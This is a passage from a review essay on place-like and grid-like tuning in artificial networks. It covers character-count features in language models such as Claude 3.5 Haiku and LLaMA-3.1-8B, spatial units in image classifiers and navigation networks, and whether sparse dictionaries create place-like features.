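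In the models with clear counting, three dimensions accounted for 94 to 98 percent of the variance in the averages, so their curves were simpler than Haiku's. T-Tech also found features with hill-shaped tuning curves in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One LLaMA feature peaked at about 62 characters. The 20 features that varied most with position had peaks spread across nearly the whole line. In GPT-2, the tuning was less clean and more concentrated at the edges of the line.

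In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Martorell found no units for single squares of the grid. This is compatible with T-Tech's result, because Martorell tested the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time, while T-Tech examined directions that a sparse autoencoder had found. Using a sparse autoencoder to search for features on the grid would be a fairer test for place-like tuning.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also studied LLaMA-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* and found that the average representations for successive counts follow a helix. As the count increases, the helix circles in two dimensions and rises almost steadily in the third. The third dimension is close to an axis code, which explains how a linear probe can recover the count from a representation that is curved overall. Removing these three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, whereas removing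 three random dimensions had almost no effect.

They then tested whether a cleaner helix would improve the model. They trained a small set of added weights to move the activations closer to an ideal helix, without training the model on its predictions. On lines of up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

The cleaner helix explains only part of this improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied just the helix from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Training must therefore have also changed other activity that helps the model use the count or estimate the line width.

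### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for the same structure in four other tasks. These involved the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers. They used two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, but had sparse autoencoders only for the Gemma models.

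For each quantity, they averaged the activations at each value and ranked the features by how much their activity varied between values. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its average, and monotonic if it only rose or only fell. The table gives results for the Gemma models as counts out of the top 20 features at the most selective layer.

| Quantity | Dimensions for 90% of the variance | Selective features (2B / 9B model) | Monotonic features (2B / 9B model) |
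|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15 / 9 | 4 / 5 |
| Table column | 1 | not given | not given |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 |
| Table row | 3–4 | 8 / 10 | 2 / 1 |
| Number size | 4–5 | 12 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column have place-like features, while indentation and table row have weaker ones that mostly mark the lowest value. The tuning curves for number size were erratic and followed no clear order, although linear probes could partly recover the size.

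The evidence for place-like tuning of bracket depth is weak. The three example features are active at depth 0, rise steadily with depth, or peak at the greatest depth, so none peaks at an intermediate depth. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, which suggests that the single main dimension mostly separates depth 0 from the rest. Variation along one dimension also looks more like an axis code than like Haiku's six-dimensional curve. In the larger Gemma model, bracket depth had slightly fewer selective features than table rows or number size.

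Bassi and Tomar propose that a clean one-dimensional representation appears when the token alone determines the value. Bracket depth doesn't fit this proposal, because the same closing bracket can occur at any depth. Character count doesn't fit either, because it depends on every token since the last line break and still produced the clearest place-like features.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main dimensions of a token's activity with those from a token that had a different value. For brackets, indentation and tables, this lowered the probes' accuracy by 26 to 83 percentage points, while replacing random dimensions lowered it by at most one. They point out that this tests what a probe can read, not what the model uses to write text.

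Attention heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the values for indentation much more than those in the Gemma models did. The heads that rearranged these values most also kept them in order, as the boundary heads in Haiku do. For number size, Qwen3-4B's heads rearranged the values without keeping them in order. Qwen3-4B showed the strongest rearrangement, but the study could not test whether it also had place-like features because the model had no sparse autoencoder.

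Gurnee and colleagues had found rippled curves in Haiku for both the rows and columns of larger tables, and features for particular rows and columns. The results may differ because the two studies used different models, or because they sampled and analysed the tables differently.

Some ordered concepts seem to need little more than a straight line. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that each of three sets of ordered words in a pretrained language model varied along a direction that followed its order. Size adjectives followed their order most closely, from words for small things to "enormous" and "gigantic". A straight line is enough to tell which of two sizes is larger, but breaking a line of text correctly requires comparing two counts to within a few characters, which may be why character counts lie on a more strongly curved path.

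## What place-like tuning does and does not prove

A place-like tuning curve alone does not show that a unit in an artificial network belongs to a system for representing place, although neuroscientists usually assume this about place cells in the hippocampus. Place-like units can appear in networks that have no spatial task, and a designer or a method of analysis can introduce the pattern. Even in a network that does navigate, navigation may depend mostly on other units.

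### Place units in image classifiers

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, searched for place cells in networks that classify photographs of objects. They built a virtual laboratory and moved a simulated agent around a square area inside it. At each of 289 locations, the agent took 24 pictures, turning 15 degrees between them. They fed the pictures to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and to a vision transformer. The networks processed each picture separately and received no information about movement.

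They then mapped each unit's average activation across the floor and applied criteria from neuroscience. A place unit had to have a field covering at least 10 pixels of the map and at most half of its area. A border unit had to be clearly more active near one wall than in the centre, and a direction unit had to respond mainly when the agent faced a certain way. Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, in both early and late layers. Most of them combined several kinds of tuning, often place with direction.

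Networks with random weights also contained such units, so training isn't needed to produce them. They probably arise because the view changes gradually as the agent moves. A unit that responds to some visual pattern, even an arbitrary one, will respond most strongly from certain spots and less as the agent moves away from them, which looks like a place field when plotted on a map of the floor.

The criteria also fail to separate a place code from coordinates. A unit could encode a rectified x coordinate, with zero activation in the western half of the area and activation that rises steadily with x in the eastern half. On the 17×17 map, its activation would average 7 within three columns of the east wall and 1.36 in the centre. The border score is usually the difference between these averages divided by their sum, which gives 0.67, above the cutoff of 0.5. The unit would also be active in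 a single patch covering 47 percent of the area, so it would count as both a border unit and a place unit.

Luo, Mok and Love next fitted linear decoders to pictures from 30 percent of the locations and tested the decoders on pictures from the rest. The decoders predicted the agent's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall better than guessing, in untrained networks as well as trained ones. When the researchers removed the most place-like units and fitted new decoders to the remaining units, location errors hardly changed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the decoder did more damage, though the remaining units still carried some information about location. The researchers concluded that spatial cell types are inevitable in complex networks and unnecessary for spatial cognition.

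The removal experiment shows only that other units carry the same information as the place-like units, because the researchers fitted a new decoder each time. They did not test whether a brain area or later layer whose connections had already adapted to the place-like units could do without them.

### The reviewers' objections and the reply

eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with its reviews, and the journal's assessment called the findings important but the evidence incomplete. One of the three reviewers suspected that the result depended on the scenes, because the walls near the agent had distinctive oriented features that simple visual filters could use to identify a location. This reviewer also noted that place cells keep firing in the dark, when a network that relies on pictures would have no input. Another reviewer asked why the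 analysis left out grid cells, and wondered whether many hippocampus researchers had already stopped relying on cell types.

The third reviewer noted that only a small minority of the units were place units that did not depend on the agent's heading, whereas many hippocampal cells depend on it only weakly. When an experimenter moves a landmark, the preferred directions of real head-direction cells also rotate together, including those of cells that fire when the animal faces away from the landmark. Cells that each responded separately to what the animal saw would not do this. The reviewer added that neuroscientists have also manipulated place cells, so their case for the cells' role does not rest on tuning curves alone. Dismissing real place cells as by-products would require showing that they are no better tuned than the units in a control network.

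Luo, Mok and Love replied that they were offering a null model, not a model of the brain. If a network without any spatial purpose meets the criteria for a cell type, meeting them can't show that a cell has a special role. They planned to blur the pictures to match rodent vision, vary the room and test for remapping.

The objections don't refute this more modest claim, and it applies directly to artificial networks, where the control is easy to run. Anyone who reports place-like units in a trained network can run the same search on a copy with random weights. The size of the difference matters because an untrained network may already do fairly well, as it did with latitude and longitude in the Manhattan taxi experiments.

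Martorell's six-format requirement helps rule out units that only respond to certain tokens, but neither it nor the shuffled counts test what training contributes. Running the same prompts through an untrained copy of LLaMA would show how many coordinate and border units come from the text and the architecture alone.

### Grid units and the choice of target

Networks that have to navigate should provide better evidence, because they need to represent position. Many of them perform *path integration*, keeping track of position by adding up their own movements. In 2018, two groups (Cueva and Wei; Banino and colleagues) reported that networks trained to do this developed units like grid cells. Other researchers have disputed such results ever since.

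Dorrell and Whittington review the dispute. Cueva and Wei trained their network to output x and y, and its grids were often square instead of triangular. Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in one layer of a large network, where training randomly switched off many units at each step. Sorscher and colleagues later raised the concern that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) compared two navigation networks with a non-spatial one, a small classifier of digits and photographs.

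Sorscher and colleagues obtained clearer triangular lattices by training networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells. These cells had an unusual tuning curve, with a central peak surrounded by a ring where activity dips below the baseline. Subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one produces this shape. In 2022 Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that grid units appeared only with certain parameter settings. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer and colleagues published two further responses.

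The shape of the target explains much of the pattern. Suppose the narrow curve has width σ and the wide one 2σ, with equal areas. The strength of the target at spatial frequency *k* is then

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$$

This is zero at *k* = 0 and greatest near *k* = 0.96/σ, where the wave repeats every 6.5σ. If σ is 10 cm, the strongest wave repeats every 65 cm. An ordinary bell-shaped place field has only the first term, which is strongest at *k* = 0, so it sets no particular spacing. A network that reproduces the unusual targets with limited resources will represent the strongest waves first. If activity can't be negative, the best combination of these waves is a triangular lattice. The designer's choice of σ therefore also sets the approximate spacing of the grid.

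Dorrell and Whittington don't think the sensitivity to parameters rules out the model, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the target a more serious problem, since real place fields look more like ordinary bell curves than the target does, and many realistic choices of place cell produce no grids. A reviewer of their paper was more concerned about the parameters, because researchers who adjust a network until grid units appear can't also use it to find out what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington answered that every such theory has parameters or strong assumptions, and that researchers should report the range in which it works. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of the brain, but the grid units still aren't independent evidence that path integration produces grids, because the target already favoured that pattern.

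The grid units may not do the path integration. Schøyen and colleagues and Pettersen and colleagues found that some of these networks could track position without them. According to Dorrell and Whittington, units with band-shaped fields seem to do the path integration instead. Such a unit's activity rises and falls repeatedly as the agent moves in one direction and stays the same as it moves at right angles to that direction. Chu and colleagues explain that the network splits the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones, then builds grid units from the bands because the training target rewards grid units. The part of the network that tracks position therefore resembles a pair of repeating coordinates, and a researcher who looked only for familiar cell types could easily miss it.

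Experiments on animals have provided a kind of evidence that we don't have for these networks. Removing a certain receptor from areas near the hippocampus in mice disrupted their grid cells but not their other spatial cells, and made the mice worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington had called such evidence "specific and strong", but agreed to moderate that wording after reviewers pointed out other interpretations.

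### Models that learn place units

Pettersen and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one time step to the next, to track its position in six simulated environments. The network received its velocity and a signal that identified the environment, but never its position. Most active output units developed a single rounded place field, while the active units in the recurrent layer mainly responded to boundaries. When the network moved to another environment, the output units' maps became unrelated to the old ones, and the old maps returned when the network went back. The boundary units kept their preferred locations but changed how strongly they responded. The network developed no grid units.

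The place fields are partly built into the task. Training rewarded accurate position estimates, and the network could produce these only through the averaging decoder described earlier, which gives each output unit one centre and then averages the centres. An axis code cannot give accurate estimates with this decoder. On a 100 cm track, a unit whose activity rises steadily from zero at the west end has its centre at 67 cm, and a unit whose activity falls steadily to zero at the east end has its centre at 33 cm. Every other non-negative straight-line tuning curve has its centre between these two. However many such units the network has, the estimate stays in the middle third of the track, so it is at least 33 cm wrong at the ends.

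The designers did not specify the shape of each field, but they had ruled out coordinates in the output layer before training began. The boundary units are more informative because the decoder did not read the recurrent layer directly. These units support the older proposal that place cells can get their fields from boundary cells.

Pettersen, Rogge and Lepperød (2024), in *Learning Place Cell Representations and Context-Dependent Remapping*, used no decoder during training. They rewarded a network for matching the similarity of its activity **p** at two locations to a target that depends on the distance between them:

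$$e^{-\lVert \mathbf{p}(x)-\mathbf{p}(x')\rVert^2} \approx \beta + (1-\beta)\,e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The network also had to keep its activity low and non-negative. Its units developed place fields, which became larger as σ increased. The lower limit β, the similarity the network should give to distant locations, influenced how many fields each unit had.

As in the analysis by Sengupta and colleagues described earlier, place fields and a rotated version of them satisfy the similarity target equally well, so the ban on negative activity matters here too. Remapping also follows from the training objective. When the researchers added a context signal, they rewarded dissimilar activity in dissimilar contexts, and the maps became unrelated.

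Dorrell and Whittington compared the best non-negative codes for position under different requirements. The table gives their results for populations with few neurons.

| What the code has to do | Linear measure of similarity | Nonlinear measure of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Represent position | Place cells | Place cells with many irregular fields |
| Represent position and allow path integration | Grid cells with one spacing | Grid cells with several spacings |

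With more neurons than positions, place cells were best under all four combinations, so place-like units in a large non-negative population are weak evidence about the task. In smaller populations, the best tuning depends more on the task. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* describes a similar division in recurrent networks, which tend to develop grid-like units when they learn path integration and place-like units when they learn to reconstruct their sensory input.

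These models show that a certain objective is enough to produce place-like units, but not that those units are important to the network. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) describes a navigation network whose hidden units, like many rodent place cells, had stable place fields and little or no preference for direction. The units with the strongest connections to the output tended to have less selective place tuning, so ranking units by their resemblance to place cells would have put many of the most influential ones near the bottom.

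### How sparsity produces localised fields

Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, simulated an animal that learned from what it saw. The first part of their model extracted the features of the scene that changed most slowly, which produced a distributed, grid-like representation of position and heading. Localised place fields appeared only after a final step made this representation sparse, meaning that only a few units were active at a time. The way the simulated animal moved determined whether the model developed place cells, head-direction cells or cells for the viewed location.

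Sparse dictionaries apply a similar pressure to a language model's activations, and a small calculation shows how they could turn pure coordinates into place-like features. Suppose the first number in a model's activation is always 2 when the prompt contains a grid, and the second represents the agent's column, running from −2 in column 1 to 2 in column 5. The activation is then (2, −2) in column 1, (2, 0) in column 3 and (2, 2) in column 5. All five points lie on a straight line, so this is an exact axis code.

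A dictionary could describe these points with one feature for the presence of a grid and two ramps, one for columns to the right of the middle and one for columns to the left. It needs two ramps because feature activations can't be negative. A second dictionary could have features that point towards columns 1, 3 and 5, and represent column 4 as a mixture of the features for columns 3 and 5. A third could have one feature per column. If every feature direction has length 1, all three dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but they differ in total feature activity.

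| Agent's column | Grid feature and ramps | Features for columns 1, 3 and 5 | One feature per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Average | 3.20 | 2.50 | 2.43 |

Training penalises feature activity, so it favours the place-like dictionaries over the one that matches the model's own code. In the second dictionary, the middle feature's activations across the five columns are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. This is a small place field, although nothing in the model itself peaks at column 3. Limiting the number of active features would also favour one feature per column, because the grid feature is active together with a ramp in every column except the middle one.

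The same thing happens on a smooth curve. Non-negative features can't cancel each other, so the most efficient way to rebuild a point is to use features whose directions are close to it. Each feature is then active along one stretch of the curve, and the features together tile it.

This depends on the activation's direction changing with position. If the second number were 0 instead of 2, columns 4 and 5 would lie in the same direction and differ only in length, and one ramp feature would describe both as efficiently as two separate features. Many dictionaries subtract a fixed vector from every activation, which would remove a constant present in all texts but not one present only in prompts about grids.

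### Do dictionaries find place-like features or create them?

The sparse dictionary used to find the ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku may explain their place-like tuning. The dictionary had 10 million features to describe 150 counts, along with everything else in the text. The counts lie along a curve, and a sparse description of a curve should tile it, with each feature covering one stretch. Because a vector's direction matters more than its length in a transformer, any useful code for position is likely to change the direction. A sparse dictionary should therefore produce place-like features for many kinds of position code, including some that consist of coordinates.

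The similar ranges that Gurnee and colleagues found with dictionaries of different sizes do not settle the matter. In the calculation for the grid, going from ramps to three place-like features lowers the average activity by 22 percent, but going from three to five lowers it by only another 3 percent. Dictionaries of different sizes could therefore end up with a similar number of place-like features. Where larger dictionaries do split features into narrower ones, as Barez and colleagues report for features in general, the width of a field depends partly on the researcher's choice of dictionary size.

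Dictionaries do not always produce bumps. None of Bassi and Tomar's example features for bracket depth peaked at an intermediate depth. We would expect this if a dictionary divides a path only if the path changes direction, but the average activations for most depths were so similar that there was little to divide.

Some of the evidence does not depend on training a sparse dictionary. Interventions based on the average activation for each character count changed how Haiku and LLaMA-3.1-8B broke lines, so the position code in these models is real and the models use it. However, the dictionary may have introduced the division of that code into separate place-like pieces.

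An experimenter could test for separate pieces without using the dictionary's labels. They would average the activations recorded in columns 1 and 5 of the grid and insert the result while the model chooses a move. If the model uses coordinates, this average is the normal activation for column 3, and the agent should move as if it were there. If the model has a separate unit for each column, the average half-activates the units for columns 1 and 5 and leaves the one for column 3 inactive. The model might then act as if the agent were in column 1 or column 5, or become unreliable.

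In the hippocampus, sparsity is a property of the place cells' own activity, and it may explain why their fields are localised. These cells are physical neurons that send spikes to other neurons. The features of a sparse dictionary, by contrast, belong to a separate model that a researcher has trained. The next layer of the language model receives the original activations rather than these features.

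### Whose position is it?

A rat's place cells mainly track the rat's own location. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* argues that a place cell may signal that the animal is by the door, for example, but carry no information about how two other things are arranged, such as whether the door is by the window. If someone moves the door without the animal noticing, the place field moves with it. Place cells also respond to cues from the animal's own movement, which helps explain why they can keep firing in the dark.

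Artificial agents that move and see come closest to this situation. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that 22.9 percent of one agent's units responded in the same region across different environments, and 6.4 percent responded next to a landmark wherever the landmark was. Another 65.8 percent depended on both location and landmarks. Many of the units in the first group were most active near the edges of the environment. The paper compares them to boundary cells and to hippocampal neurons that remap little or not at all, so even here the tuning matches more than one type of cell.

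In Martorell's experiment, the agent is a character in a text. The prompt describes the agent's square in the same way as the goal's, so LLaMA never has to work out the agent's location from earlier moves. A unit that follows the agent would therefore represent where one thing is in a scene that the model is not part of, which is closer to knowing an object's location than to knowing one's own.

Haiku's character count is more like an animal's own position. The count grows by the length of each token, much as a rat's estimate of its position changes with each step. A line break resets the count, as a familiar landmark might correct the rat's estimate. But attention gives Haiku direct access to the earlier tokens of the line, so it can recompute its position at every token. A rat in the dark must update its last estimate, so its errors accumulate.

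The contrast is not absolute, since some neurons in monkeys respond to the place the animal is looking at, and a rat's place cells sometimes fire in sequence for places where the rat is not. An experimenter could still test which kind of position a unit in a language model represents by describing a grid with two characters, asking the model to move one, and then asking it to move the other without changing the scene. A unit that represents the position of the character the model is controlling should change its activity when the instruction changes. A unit that responds whenever anything occupies its preferred square represents a location in the described scene. A unit that keeps following the same character, whichever one the model is moving, represents that character's position.
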